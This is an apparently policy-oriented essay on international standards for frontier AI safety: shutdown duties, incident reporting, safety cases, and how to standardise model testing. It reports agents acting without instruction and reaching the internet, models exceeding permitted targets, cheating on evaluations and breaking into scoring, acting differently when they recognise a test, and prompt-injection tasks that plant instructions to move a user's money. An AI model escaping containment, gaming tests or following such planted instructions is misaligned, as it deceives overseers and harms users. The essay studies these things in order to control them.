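OpenAI says it has paused internal training and held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet its safety standards, but it made those decisions itself. A general duty to maintain shutdown policies doesn't specify which events require a stop. Under such a duty, one developer might pause only the affected agent and another the entire run. A standard could at least set a maximum time between an alert and a shutdown and require regular drills. It would also have to cover anything an agent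 has left on outside systems, because that remains after the run ends.

### Incident reports

A developer files an incident report to tell a government, and ideally other developers, what went wrong. The US agencies define a "control incident" as one in which agents take significant actions without instruction and thereby compromise the limits their operator has set. A near miss is an event that stopped short of this but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of it. The National Law Review contrasts control incidents, in which the AI system is the source of the problem, with ordinary cybersecurity incidents, in which a computer system is the target.

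This definition can cover the September event at OpenAI even if the model did no damage after reaching the internet. A definition based on harm could leave the event out, and other developers would miss a warning about a weakness they may share.

If an outsider hides instructions in a web page and an agent follows them, the agencies treat the agent's action as instructed, so it doesn't count as a control incident. But the damage would be the same if the agent had acted without instructions, and the developer might need weeks to find out which had happened. It would be safer to require a report in both cases and settle the cause later.

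The European Commission's Code has a separate commitment on serious incidents. Its recitals explain that developers must keep relevant information before anything goes wrong, because by the time they learn of an incident the evidence may be scattered or overwritten. In the July attack, for example, OpenAI took a week after the attack ended to connect it to its own agents, and a deadline that starts when a developer becomes aware of an incident would not have started until then. The Code also states that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, which should make developers a little less reluctant to report.

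Under the US practices, reporting control incidents and near misses to NIST and the National Security Agency is voluntary, although other laws may require a report on the same event. The UK government is considering reporting rules through its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, warned in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that these might apply only to victims, such as operators of essential services, and not to AI companies. In that case, Hugging Face rather than OpenAI would have had to report, and only if it counted as an essential service.

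Near misses need a narrower definition before anyone can enforce a duty to report them. Agents in a large training run may try thousands of forbidden actions that the sandbox blocks. Requiring a report on every attempt would give regulators more than they could review, but letting the developer choose which ones matter would allow it to leave out the embarrassing ones. One option is to require individual reports when an agent gets past at least one barrier and a periodic count of the rest.

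### Evidence before release

Before putting a model on the EU market, a signatory to the Code has to complete a full assessment, in which it identifies the serious risks, analyses each one, and decides whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, it adds safeguards and assesses the risks again. The analysis combines tests of the model with other information, such as past incidents and the abilities of competing models. It should also consider the software around the model and the computing power available when it runs, since either can make a safeguard less effective.

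The developer reports to the AI Office on what it has done. Officials can examine this report, but the developer also writes the criteria for acceptable risk. Two companies could estimate the same chance that their models would help someone carry out a major cyberattack, and one could release its model while the other withheld its own, each following its own framework. An international standard would need at least some common limits to prevent this.

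Britain and the US have less formal arrangements. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee points out that AISI depends on voluntary cooperation, which doesn't guarantee access to a model before release, or any action when its assessment differs from the company's. The US framework for early access is also voluntary, and Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* reports that the government doesn't plan to publish the details of how it evaluates models. So outsiders can't tell what evidence would lead officials to object.

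### Safety cases

AISI defines a safety case as a structured argument that a system is safe in a specific setting, during either training or deployment. The developer starts with a claim, breaks it into smaller ones and gives evidence for each. A reviewer can then challenge a specific claim, which is harder to do with a long list of test results.

Suppose a developer wants to show that agents in a planned reinforcement-learning run won't harm anyone outside the company. Its argument might look like this:

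| Claim | Evidence | Possible weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Agents can't reach the live internet | The developer's strongest existing models tried to get out and failed | The new model may become better at escaping than the models that tested the sandbox |
| If an agent does get out, staff will know within 20 minutes | Replays of past incidents and planted examples | The new model may behave in ways that the monitors have never seen |
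| Staff can stop the agent before it does harm | Timed shutdown drills | The drills may assume that an attack takes hours when it takes minutes |

Altman says that OpenAI now writes explicit safety cases before frontier reinforcement-learning runs that it expects to increase capability significantly. On 29 September 2026, the company proposed industry practices for alignment (training a model to act as its developer intends), containment and monitoring. The proposal covers only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment. In it, OpenAI is more cautious than Altman's statement might suggest, calling safety cases an "aspirational north star" and saying it is still working on a framework to codify the practices. By November, OpenAI was requiring a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, or from internal use to public release.

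Critics can object that safety science isn't ready for this. Engineers who write a safety case for an aircraft know a great deal about how its parts fail, but nobody knows as much about a large AI model. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds a notable lack of stable scientific consensus and argues that new safety practices often fit poorly with established risk management. OpenAI concedes much of this, saying that the complexity added by each new level of capability makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. A weak safety case could do harm if it looked formal enough to persuade executives to approve a training run they would otherwise have questioned.

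Test results may also mislead. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model that recognises a test might also behave well only during the test. OpenAI therefore wants developers to track how often models notice that they are being tested and to set levels at which this blocks further progress. But that requires a reliable way to detect such awareness, and a model may not mention it in its reasoning.

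The reply is that a safety case needn't prove that a model is safe in every situation. The one in the table covers a single run in a known environment and doesn't depend on the model having good intentions. Engineers can test much of it by attacking the sandbox, planting bad behaviour and timing the shutdown. If they can't support a claim, that is a reason to strengthen the controls or postpone the run. Altman makes a similar argument for slowing development when safety cases and monitoring need time to catch up.

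This reply works fairly well for containment, though the table's first weakness remains, because the developer has to use evidence from existing models to argue about one that doesn't exist yet. The developer could reduce this weakness by pausing training at intervals and letting the partly trained model attack a secure copy of the sandbox. The reply is much weaker for a claim that a model is safe to release because its aims are good, since a developer can't isolate the outside world or test everything users will ask. A standard could reasonably require safety cases for training runs now and demand less certainty from claims about alignment, as long as developers kept other safeguards in place.

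Somebody also has to be willing to reject a bad case. OpenAI says its Safety Advisory Group may review decisions about whether its protections are sufficient, and that a board committee may oversee those decisions. The people who judge whether a run can go ahead are therefore part of the organisation that wants to carry it out.

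## What a testing standard would have to specify

Safety cases, capability thresholds and release decisions all depend on test results, but two competent laboratories can get different results from the same model. In late 2024, government institutes in the US, the UK and Singapore tested Meta's open-weight model Llama-3.1 405B on the same primary-school maths problems. All three teams showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. According to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), the US team measured 96.4% accuracy and the Singapore team 89.9%.

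The teams compared code and transcripts and traced the gap to how each program picked the final answer out of the model's text and how much text it let the model write. Singapore's figure then rose to 96.2%. If a law had imposed extra duties at 90%, whether it applied would have depended on those two settings.

### Three rounds of joint testing

That exercise was the first of three by the Network, which links the AI institutes of ten governments. The second, in February 2025, examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages. Singapore, Japan and the UK led it, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025).

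*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng et al., 2026) reports on the third and largest exercise, which tested agents. Every Network member except the US took part, although one test set ran on American code. The participants wanted to learn how to test agents and treated the scores as secondary.

In one strand, Singapore tested two models for fraud and leaks of sensitive information, with 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks openly asked for something harmful, such as finding a fake passport. Others were harmless requests, but a file the agent had to read might contain a planted instruction to send the user's money to a stranger. The rest were ordinary jobs that an agent could easily mishandle, such as posting a batch of tweets when one contains a password. Human annotators judged that the larger model passed about 46% of the tasks on average and the smaller one about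 23%. These figures are rough because each model did each task only once per language, and a two-point difference amounts to about three tasks.

In the other strand, the UK, the EU and Australia gave two open models a set of 40 professional-level hacking puzzles, called Cybench, and an easier set of 79, called Intercode. The models had ten attempts at each puzzle, and the testers then varied one setting at a time. The choice of puzzle set affected success most. Rewording the instructions or removing a single tool made no significant difference. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's output more random, lowered Model E's success rate but not Model F's. The report's closing summary mistakenly reverses this result, and readers can catch the error only because the detailed results are public.

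A standard would have to settle at least seven matters before two laboratories could compare their results.

| What to fix | What the test report would state | What can go wrong otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Model and safeguards | Exact version, who hosted it, which safeguards were on | Testers mistake a product's refusals for the limits of the model |
| Surrounding software | Memory, tools, internet access, limits on time and text | One laboratory's model can keep notes and the other's can't |
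| Tasks | Version of the task set, and evidence that each task is solvable | A missing file looks like a lack of ability |
| Effort to draw out abilities | How testers tuned the instructions, and on which tasks | A hurried test makes the model look weak |
| Number of runs | Attempts per task, and the margin of error | Chance looks like progress |
| Scoring rule | What counts as success, and how to treat cheating | The same transcripts produce different scores |
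| Access | What the developer let the tester see and change | Two laboratories answer different questions |

### The model and its safeguards

A testing standard would have to identify a model by more than its name, because developers update models without renaming them and hosting companies may run the same model differently. *Best Practice* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's guide for outside testers, warns that one host's copy can be materially less capable than another's. A host might limit how much text the model can take in, or store its weights less precisely to save memory. The guide recommends running a few tasks first and investigating if the scores differ much from published ones.

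A standard would have to be just as precise about which safeguards are on during a test. OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes a test of whether models go beyond their permitted targets when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time "without production safeguards", and GPT-6 Astra did so 0% of the time. The comparison mentions safeguards only for Sol. If Astra had its safeguards on, the improvement could have come from the safeguards, the model or both.

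A standard should require tests for dangerous abilities both with safeguards on, which measures what a customer can get from the product, and with safeguards off, which comes closer to measuring what a thief could do with stolen weights. It should keep the two results separate.

### The software around the model

Testers connect a model to its tasks through a harness, the software that passes it information, stores its notes and carries out its actions. The choice of harness can greatly affect a model's score. In ARC-AGI-3, for example, models have to work out the rules of unfamiliar games. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, reports that Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

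ARC Prize's standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it saves. Its "Provider Adapter" also preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work. Astra scored higher with the adapter, and the run cost less, at about $19,000 against $26,000. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter even with its reasoning effort set to "none". That is 34 points higher than its score at maximum effort in the standard harness.

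OpenAI had already argued in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), that Sol's low scores came largely from a harness that lacked the same two features. But after Astra's release, news outlets compared Astra's 99.9% in the adapter with Sol's 7.8% in the standard harness. TNW admits that it made this mistake. The like-for-like comparison is Astra's 62.7% with Sol's 7.8%, which is still a large improvement.

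In the joint exercise, changing the instructions or tools had much smaller effects, but the changes were minor and the models fairly weak. Testers can't know in advance which details will matter for a new model, so they have to record them all.

A single official harness wouldn't solve the problem either. The Network advises laboratories to score outputs the same way every time, but to let the set-up vary when the aim is to find out what a model can do. For cyberattack ability, a standard could require one result from a common harness, to compare models, and another from the best harness the tester can build. The second matters more for safety because attackers can choose their own software.

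### The tasks

Once a standard has defined "cyberattack ability", it has to specify tasks that measure it. In the joint exercise, both models did far better on Intercode than on Cybench, so a developer free to choose the tasks could make the same model look capable or harmless. The difficulty of the tasks also needs regular review, because a set that every new model solves can no longer show which is more capable.

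Testers also have to check that the tasks work. The agents in one Intercode puzzle had instructions to use a file called "encrypt.txt" when the real file was "encrypt.py", and that error directly caused four of ten attempts to fail. In another puzzle, the agents couldn't download a file that opened normally in a web browser. A keyword search found signs of faults like these in 40% of Model F's failed attempts and 13% of Model E's. The puzzles could still be solved in other ways, but the scores may have understated what the models could do.

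Publishing the tasks would help laboratories reproduce each other's work, but developers could then train on them, deliberately or by accident. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post by Canada's AI Safety Institute on the website of the country's industry department (ISED), argues that testers need to withhold a large proportion of a test set to reduce this risk substantially. It suggests that impartial bodies such as the Network's members could keep the withheld tasks. Two laboratories could then use the same secret tasks if both had access to them.

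Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, so the Network wants testers to report any sign of this beside the results.

### The effort to draw out abilities

A model may fail a task because nobody has found a good way to ask it to do the task. Testers call improving the instructions and settings "elicitation". In the Network's first exercise, the teams deliberately put different amounts of effort into elicitation for a reading-comprehension test. The British and Singaporean teams gave basic instructions and got scores of 73.3 and 77.5. The American team wrote more detailed instructions, had the model reason step by step, and got 82.7.

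A low score can suit a developer that wants to release its model, so a standard can't leave the amount of testing effort entirely to the developer. It could set a minimum budget and require testers to continue until more effort stops raising the score. Seah and colleagues tried something similar by raising the limit on how much text a model could process and generate. Doubling it from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens produced almost no extra successes, and most of the benefit came before one million. They caution that a more capable model might make better use of the extra tokens, so a limit that was generous for the two models tested could be too low for the next.

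Too much tuning can also inflate a score. If testers adjust their instructions on the same questions they use for the final result, they may find wording that works only for those questions. The Network calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. As a starting point, it suggests exploring with two to five tasks, tuning on 70–80% of the set and keeping 20–30% unseen for the final measurement. Testers should also record each change they tried, including the ones they dropped.

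### The scoring rule

METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled human would take to do tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours, about 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored runs in which the model cheated.

Suppose a model solves 40 of 100 tasks honestly, fails 30 and cheats on the other 30. Its success rate is 40% if testers count cheating as failure, 70% if they count it as success, and 57% (40 out of 70) if they leave those runs out.

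Each way of scoring runs in which a model cheats has a drawback. Counting them as failures can understate the model's ability, because it might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting them as successes credits the model for something the test wasn't meant to measure. Leaving them out may remove mostly hard tasks, which would overstate the model's ability. A standard should name one rule for the main result and require testers to report the results under the other two beside it. It should also require them to describe the cheating, because a model that breaks into its scoring system has shown hacking skill.

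When no program can check the answer, testers often use another model as a judge. In the joint exercise on fraud and leaks, one judge model disagreed with human annotators in 15–36% of cases, depending on the language, and the other in 23–41%. The judges were usually more lenient. In one task, a user asked an agent to move money from stolen accounts, and the judges classified the request as harmless. The Network wants testers to check judge models against human verdicts on a representative sample. A standard could also set a maximum rate of disagreement.

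A scoring rule can also count incompetence as safety. On tasks about sensitive information, the smaller model scored about eight percentage points better in Farsi than in English. Canada's team concluded that this was because the model was worse at carrying out planted instructions in Farsi, and the team expects models to become less safe in that language as they improve. Separate scores for refusing, trying and succeeding would distinguish safe models from incompetent ones.

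Testers also need to decide how to combine repeated attempts. A model that succeeds in 30% of independent attempts has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in ten (1 − 0.7^10). An attacker who can keep trying cares about the 97%, while a company that needs a reliable assistant cares about the 30%.

### How many runs are enough

The AI Security Institute tested two versions of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on a cyber range, a simulated network that testers use for practice attacks. The early version completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and a later one in 6 of 10. The success rate doubled, but ten attempts leave a lot to chance. A standard method for estimating the margin of error, the 95% Wilson interval, is

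(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n),

where p is the observed success rate, n is the number of attempts and z is 1.96. For 3 successes in 10, this gives a range of about 11% to 60%. For 6 in 10, the range is about 31% to 83%.

The ranges overlap heavily. That doesn't prove the two rates are the same, but comparing them directly is no more conclusive here. If both versions had a true success rate of 45%, chance would produce a gap of at least three successes in about a quarter of such comparisons. The institute would need about 42 attempts with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between success rates of 30% and 60%.

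Ten attempts can still be enough for some decisions. The early version completed the attack three times, which establishes that it could, and even the bottom of the range for its success rate is about one in nine. A regulator deciding whether the model had crossed a threshold for completing an intrusion wouldn't need to know whether the later version was better.

Supporting a claim of safety takes far more runs. If a model fails 1% of the time, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent runs is 0.99^n, which drops below 5% at 299 runs. So a laboratory needs about 300 runs without a failure to claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%, or 473 runs if one of them fails. A reported rate of 0%, like Astra's in OpenAI's test, is hard to interpret without the number of runs, because after 20 runs without a failure the true rate could still be as high as about 14%.

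However, repeating the same tasks reduces uncertainty only up to a point. In the joint cyber exercise, it levelled off after the first five attempts at each puzzle. Further attempts show how consistent a model is on those puzzles, but testing how well the result generalises requires different ones. Even 100 questions leave a wide margin of error. ISED gives the example of a model that gets 83 of 100 right, with a 95% range of 74–89%. A model that gets 87 right therefore isn't clearly better.

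### Levels of access

Two laboratories that agree on everything else may still get different results if the developer gives one of them more access to the model. A standard could define levels of access and state which one each test needs.

| What the tester can use | What the tester can find out |
|---|---|
| The public product | What an ordinary customer can get the model to do |
| The model with its safeguards switched off | What the model can do when it doesn't refuse |
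| The model's reasoning and complete logs | Whether it cheated, or mentioned that it was in a test |
| Permission to train the model further | What someone could make of it after modifying it |
| The weights | How the model works internally, and what it does on the tester's own machines |

If a developer plans to publish the weights, testers should be able to train the model further, because anyone will be able to do so after release.

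Giving testers access to a model's reasoning is harder. ARC Prize's adapter carries reasoning from one request to the next so the model can use it, but testers can't read it and could miss cheating that showed up only there.

Testers with more access also learn more secrets. ISED recommends different levels of detail for the public, for trusted bodies such as governments, and for the developer. A public report could give the score and describe the method, while the developer received the exact wording that got past its safeguards. The report should also disclose any relationship between the tester and the developer. A technical standard can't settle whether a government can force a developer to grant access, because that is a question of law.

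### Singapore's proposed standard

The most relevant international standards project is ISO/IEC 42119-8, which Singapore proposed. ISO and IEC are international bodies that publish technical standards once their national members agree on them. *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026), from the government agency Enterprise Singapore, presents the project as the first international standard of its kind for testing generative AI.

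The document covers benchmarking, in which testers score a system against fixed criteria, and red teaming, in which they try to provoke harmful or faulty behaviour. It also covers how to analyse and document the results. BSI's *ISO/IEC NP TS 42119-8*, the British standards body's copy of the proposal, limits the document to systems that take text prompts and produce text. The red teaming covers only attacks through prompts, not wider cybersecurity testing or methods such as poisoning a model's training data. The proposal sets out the concerns testers should address but does not set figures such as a minimum number of prompts.

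The proposal would help a company test a chatbot. It would be much less useful to a laboratory testing whether an agent can break into a network, because the result depends on tools and software that the proposal barely covers. It also would not establish whether ten attempts are enough.

The project is also at an early stage. It began in September 2025, according to *Artificial intelligence*, the entry for it by the German standards body DIN. ISO lists it at stage 20.00, which means a committee has registered the project and the document is under development. It is due to become a technical specification, a type of document that ISO uses for subjects still under technical development. MLCommons, a non-profit consortium that develops AI benchmarks, reports that two related documents have reached the publication stage, one on testing AI systems generally and the other on verifying and validating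 them.

### Whether it is too early to standardise

Critics can argue that a standard written now would lock in immature methods. If a government wrote them into law, developers might still be running outdated tests years later. The Network's first exercise used maths problems that its members already considered too easy to distinguish good models from one another. Its 2026 guide covers automated tests that use existing tasks, and leaves out red teaming, most of the special problems of testing agents, and studies of how much a model helps a human attacker. Those omissions include much of what a regulator would need to know about cyberattacks. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says members will pay particular attention to agents next. ISED also says that overly rigid approaches to reporting could encourage gaming or limit innovation.

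Officials in Singapore think waiting is the greater risk. *Singapore pushes faster global AI-standards framework* (Galvez, 2026) quotes Ng Cher Pong, head of the country's media and technology regulator, as saying standard-setting "cannot afford to move at a glacial pace". Choy Sauw Kook of Enterprise Singapore argues that standards have to develop alongside new technology, without waiting for markets to mature.

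One way to reconcile these positions is to standardise reporting formats before pass marks. Every laboratory would state details such as the model version, harness and number of runs, but could keep improving its tests. If everyone had printed the harness beside each ARC-AGI-3 score, fewer people would have compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. ISED points out that the US institute already has a report template, and says such templates are useful as long as they stay flexible.

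A standard report format is a good answer to the worry about immature methods, since it should go out of date more slowly than a set of test puzzles. But regulators would still need rules for acting on the results, and developers would still set their own limits. Governments could start with pass marks for the few abilities where a single success is strong evidence, such as completing an intrusion without human help, and give each pass mark an expiry date. Pass marks for claims that a model almost never does something dangerous could come later, because testing those claims requires hundreds of runs and much better ways to tell whether the model has recognised that it is being tested.

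## Who writes the technical standards

Someone has to set the number of test runs, the scoring rule and the other details that make two laboratories' results comparable. National standards bodies do this work through ISO and IEC, governments do some of it through a United Nations agency, and Europe has its own bodies. AI institutes and developers have also started writing guidance. None of these groups can bind developers directly, so they differ mainly in how fast they work, how much they know about frontier models and whose agreement they have.

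### ISO and IEC

ISO and IEC are private organisations with a joint committee on AI, JTC 1/SC 42. In August 2024 the committee had 39 participating members and 26 observers, according to the policy brief *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024). It had published 31 standards and was working on 35 more. Countries have equal votes.

The committee doesn't choose its own subjects. It waits for a member to propose one, as Singapore did with ISO/IEC 42119-8, its draft on testing generative AI. A full international standard then goes through these stages:

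| Stage | What happens | What the text needs to move on |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | A member suggests a project | Approval from the participating members, at least five of which must offer to work on it |
| Preparatory | A working group of experts writes a draft | Agreement among the experts that it is ready |
| Committee | Participating members comment, and the experts revise | Consensus in the committee |
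| Enquiry | National members vote over 12 weeks | Two-thirds of participating members' votes in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes against |
| Approval | Members vote on the final text over eight weeks | The same majorities (ISO skips this stage if the enquiry led to no technical changes) |
| Publication | ISO and IEC publish the standard | |

The limit on votes against a text matters more than the two-thirds rule. Suppose the only votes at the enquiry stage come from 30 participating members. If 21 are in favour and 9 against, the draft fails despite 70% support, because more than a quarter of the votes are against it. It needs at least 23 votes in favour and 7 against to pass. Since such a small minority can block a text, drafters have a reason to write "a sufficient number of runs" when they would have preferred "at least 300".

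ISO standards typically take about three years to develop. At that pace, ISO/IEC 42119-8, which was begun in September 2025, would be finished in September 2028. The committee normally reviews a standard every five years, so the first review would come in 2033, although the committee can start a revision at any time. ISO and IEC also sell most of their standards, so a small testing firm or a university group may have to pay to read the rules it is supposed to follow.

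### The ITU and the European bodies

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is the UN agency for telecommunications. Its members are governments, but companies can also join and help with drafting. The ITU's technical standards, called Recommendations, are voluntary, and most never reach a formal vote. Once a study group agrees that a draft is ready, members have four weeks to comment, and the ITU approves the draft unless someone raises a substantive objection. Recommendation F.748.44 covers benchmarks for foundation models, which are large models that developers can adapt to many uses.

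That final step is much quicker than ISO's, but the 2024 brief cites complaints that the ITU's weak procedures have produced poor or politically motivated proposals, and that some major US companies have dropped out as a result. An ITU benchmark for frontier models would be of little use if the companies that build them ignored the ITU.

CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies, also consist of national members, but they give larger countries more weight in votes on European standards. Once they adopt a standard, every member has to adopt it nationally and withdraw any conflicting national standard.

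European standards can also carry more legal weight than ISO's. If the European Commission requests a standard and cites it in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the matching part of the law. The AI Act allows this for general-purpose models. Until such a standard exists, developers can use the Code of Practice to demonstrate compliance. The standards CEN and CENELEC have been writing for the Act mainly concern "high-risk" uses such as hiring software, and they missed the Commission's original deadline of April 2025.

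### The Network and the Frontier Model Forum

The Network of AI institutes cannot issue formal international standards. It publishes guidance, and its first best-practice document came out in July 2026, about 20 months after the Network began. UK AISI says the document builds on NIST AI 800-2, an American text, so one member's guidance can become the starting point for all ten. Where members haven't agreed, individual institutes publish their own views. For example, France's institute advises testers with limited resources to work out first which decision a test will inform and what result would change that decision.

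The guidance is free to read, and the institutes that wrote it also test models for their governments, so they can spread it through that work. If ten institutes ask for the same details in a test report, developers that want to work with them have a reason to supply those details, even if no law requires it.

Developers have their own body, the Frontier Model Forum. In its founding statement, it said that the founding companies would set up its charter, governance and funding, and that an executive board would lead the work. It also promised an advisory board whose members would have a range of backgrounds, and said it would consult governments and civil society, though consultation would not in itself give them a vote.

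The Frontier Model Forum can publish as soon as its members agree. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, its technical report on testing for dangerous abilities, describes itself as a snapshot of current practices. The report is useful to someone drafting a standard because it records what companies have found workable, but it doesn't establish that those practices are good enough.

### Three groups of countries

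*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* compares three groups of countries that could write standards with help from their AI institutes. It rates each group for responsiveness (how quickly it can write and revise a standard), legitimacy (whether the relevant countries and interests will accept the standard) and technical expertise.

| Group | Responsiveness | Legitimacy | Expertise | Example of a suitable standard |
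|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 11 original signatories of the 2024 Seoul Declaration, all US allies or partners | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds for frontier models |
| The US and China, perhaps with the other signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents and recovering from them |
| A worldwide group, working through SC 42 | Low | High | Low | Shared methods for interpretability |

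The first group brings together countries with similar values, on the reasoning that they will find it easier to agree on how much risk to accept. They could then submit their text to SC 42 to turn it into a formal international standard. In the second group, the US and China could start with incident plans, which build trust without requiring them to agree on acceptable risk. The third group suits terminology and technical interfaces, which work better the more countries adopt them.

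These ratings are judgements, and some are open to dispute. According to the same brief, NIST lists interpretability (working out how a model reaches its outputs from what happens inside it) among the subjects that still need basic research before anyone can standardise them. It is odd to give such an immature subject to the group rated lowest for speed and expertise, and terminology would have been a better example.

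The Seoul signatories might agree on a safety threshold quickly, but China, which has some of the leading developers, would have had no part in it. According to the brief itself, China might see the process as illegitimate. Without China's agreement, the threshold wouldn't apply to training or internal use there.

### What has happened to the institutes

The Network has nearly the same members as the first group, except that it adds Kenya and includes Germany and Italy only through the EU. But the institutes have changed since 2024, the American one most of all.

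In June 2025, the Trump administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand* reports that its new tasks included helping companies develop voluntary standards, testing for national security risks and guarding against what the administration considers regulatory overreach by foreign governments. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". CAISI can still help write a test method, but it is much less likely to push for a common threshold that other governments would turn into law.

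CAISSI may also become less politically independent. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, which relays a report by The Information, describes a plan to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House in October 2026. The move could give the institute more influence over policy, but it might also make other countries less willing to treat its technical advice as neutral.

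In February 2025, the UK renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, and not on bias or freedom of speech. This narrowed the range of standards it might help write, but testing frontier models remained central to its work.

AISI and its American counterpart still work together despite these changes. AISI lists a joint assessment of the cyber abilities of Kimi K3, an open-weight model. So the high rating for expertise still looks reasonable, but the high rating for responsiveness depended on the members wanting similar things, which is now harder to assume.

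### AISI's proposed international standards

The 2024 brief argued that the UK would have to redefine or expand its institute's mandate before the institute could take a leading role in standards. The government has since begun to do this. In September 2026, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, committed the UK to working towards principles and standards for the most capable systems, and the AI Security Institute said it would play a key role. The institute followed this with a document on best practice in October.

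On 30 November, the Prime Minister's Office announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) that AISI would publish "details on new international standards for discussion" before the next G20 meeting in Miami. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* calls them "proposed international technical standards". As of 4 December, no text had appeared.

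AISI is part of one country's government, so whatever it publishes will be a British draft until other governments or a standards body adopt it. It can't submit the draft to SC 42 itself, because BSI holds the UK's seat. AISI would have to persuade BSI to propose the project, and could ask BSI to nominate AISI staff to the working group.

The best clues to what the standards would contain are AISI's October document and the four "guardrails" that Burnham announced the same day. The UK hopes to build these guardrails into a G20 agreement called the Manchester Compact. Two of them would be fairly easy to turn into technical standards. One is that developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly, so a standard could set a reporting deadline and specify what a report must contain. Another is that independent experts should be able to check how developers manage risk, and a standard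 could define the access those experts need.

The other two guardrails are harder to test. One is that AI "does what we want" and that people can tell when it goes wrong and step in. Engineers can time a shutdown drill, but nobody has a reliable general test of whether a model will do what its developers want. The other, that AI should be a force for good, is a political aim, and it is hard to see what a laboratory would measure.

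### Whether standards bodies are too slow

One argument against ISO is that a test that looks demanding when the working group first meets could be trivial by the time ISO publishes it. AISI reports that the length of the cyber tasks frontier models can complete on their own has been doubling every few months. Even if each doubling took six months, the length would grow 64-fold over a three-year ISO project. In a letter that Burnham read to MPs on 30 November, AISI also said that companies were using AI to build their next models and that there was evidence that this was speeding up development (transcript in Byrne, 2026, *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*).

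ISO and IEC have a faster option, the technical specification, which is the format planned for ISO/IEC 42119-8. It skips the worldwide enquiry vote but still needs approval from two-thirds of the participating members that vote. The committee reviews it after three years instead of five. Experts still have to write and agree on the draft, however, and a hacking test may need updating sooner than the three-year review.

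Government agencies can work much faster because they don't need dozens of countries to agree. The three US agencies published their advice on containing agents three months after the Hugging Face attack. But because other countries didn't have to agree to that advice, their governments have no particular reason to adopt it.

It therefore makes sense to leave terms and report formats, which change slowly, to SC 42. The Network could maintain the tasks, run counts and time limits, and revise them every few months. A national law could refer to both. Legislators may dislike giving legal force to a document that foreign officials can change, but each government could keep the power to reject an update. Allowing for rejection would be slower than letting the Network decide alone, but much quicker than restarting an ISO project for each change.

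Some of the delay is useful. A national member that spots an ambiguous scoring rule during the enquiry can prevent years of incompatible results between laboratories. Galvez reports that officials at SC 42's April 2026 meeting wanted more participation from emerging economies so that standards would reflect different uses of AI. Wider participation also takes time, but it matters more for a standard meant to apply worldwide.

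### Whether companies would write their own rules

Companies know the most about frontier models because they train them. The 2024 brief describes standard-setting as usually led by industry, and says that most of SC 42's members lack deep expertise in AI. Their job is to gather views in their own countries and represent them. If the only people in a country who understand containment work for a developer, the country may end up representing that developer's position on containment.

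This doesn't require bad faith. An engineer may honestly think a test is impractical because it would delay a release by a month. The Frontier Model Forum advises leaving discarded training branches out of compute totals. There may be technical reasons for this, but it could also keep a member's model under a legal threshold.

The brief proposes making the AI institutes the main advisers to their national standards bodies, because they have technical staff and don't sell models. This depends on funding, which varies widely between governments. The Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) puts the American institute's budget at about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British one's. The UK has announced another £500 million for frontier testing, cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils, but the announcement doesn't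 give a separate figure for testing.

A legal right of access to companies' models would probably do more for AISI's independence than a larger budget. AISI works with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI, but it has no statutory power to demand access to their models, which the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists as a gap. An institute that needs a company's permission to study its next model might hesitate to propose a standard that the company strongly opposes.

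Excluding companies entirely from writing the standards would be a mistake. Outsiders may not know which logs a training cluster can store or how often a monitor raises false alarms, and a rule written without that knowledge could be impossible to follow, or easy to satisfy without improving safety. It would be better for company engineers to help write the test method and for people without a stake in the result to set the pass mark. For example, an OpenAI engineer could explain how to run a cyberattack test, but wouldn't vote on how many successful attacks should delay a release.

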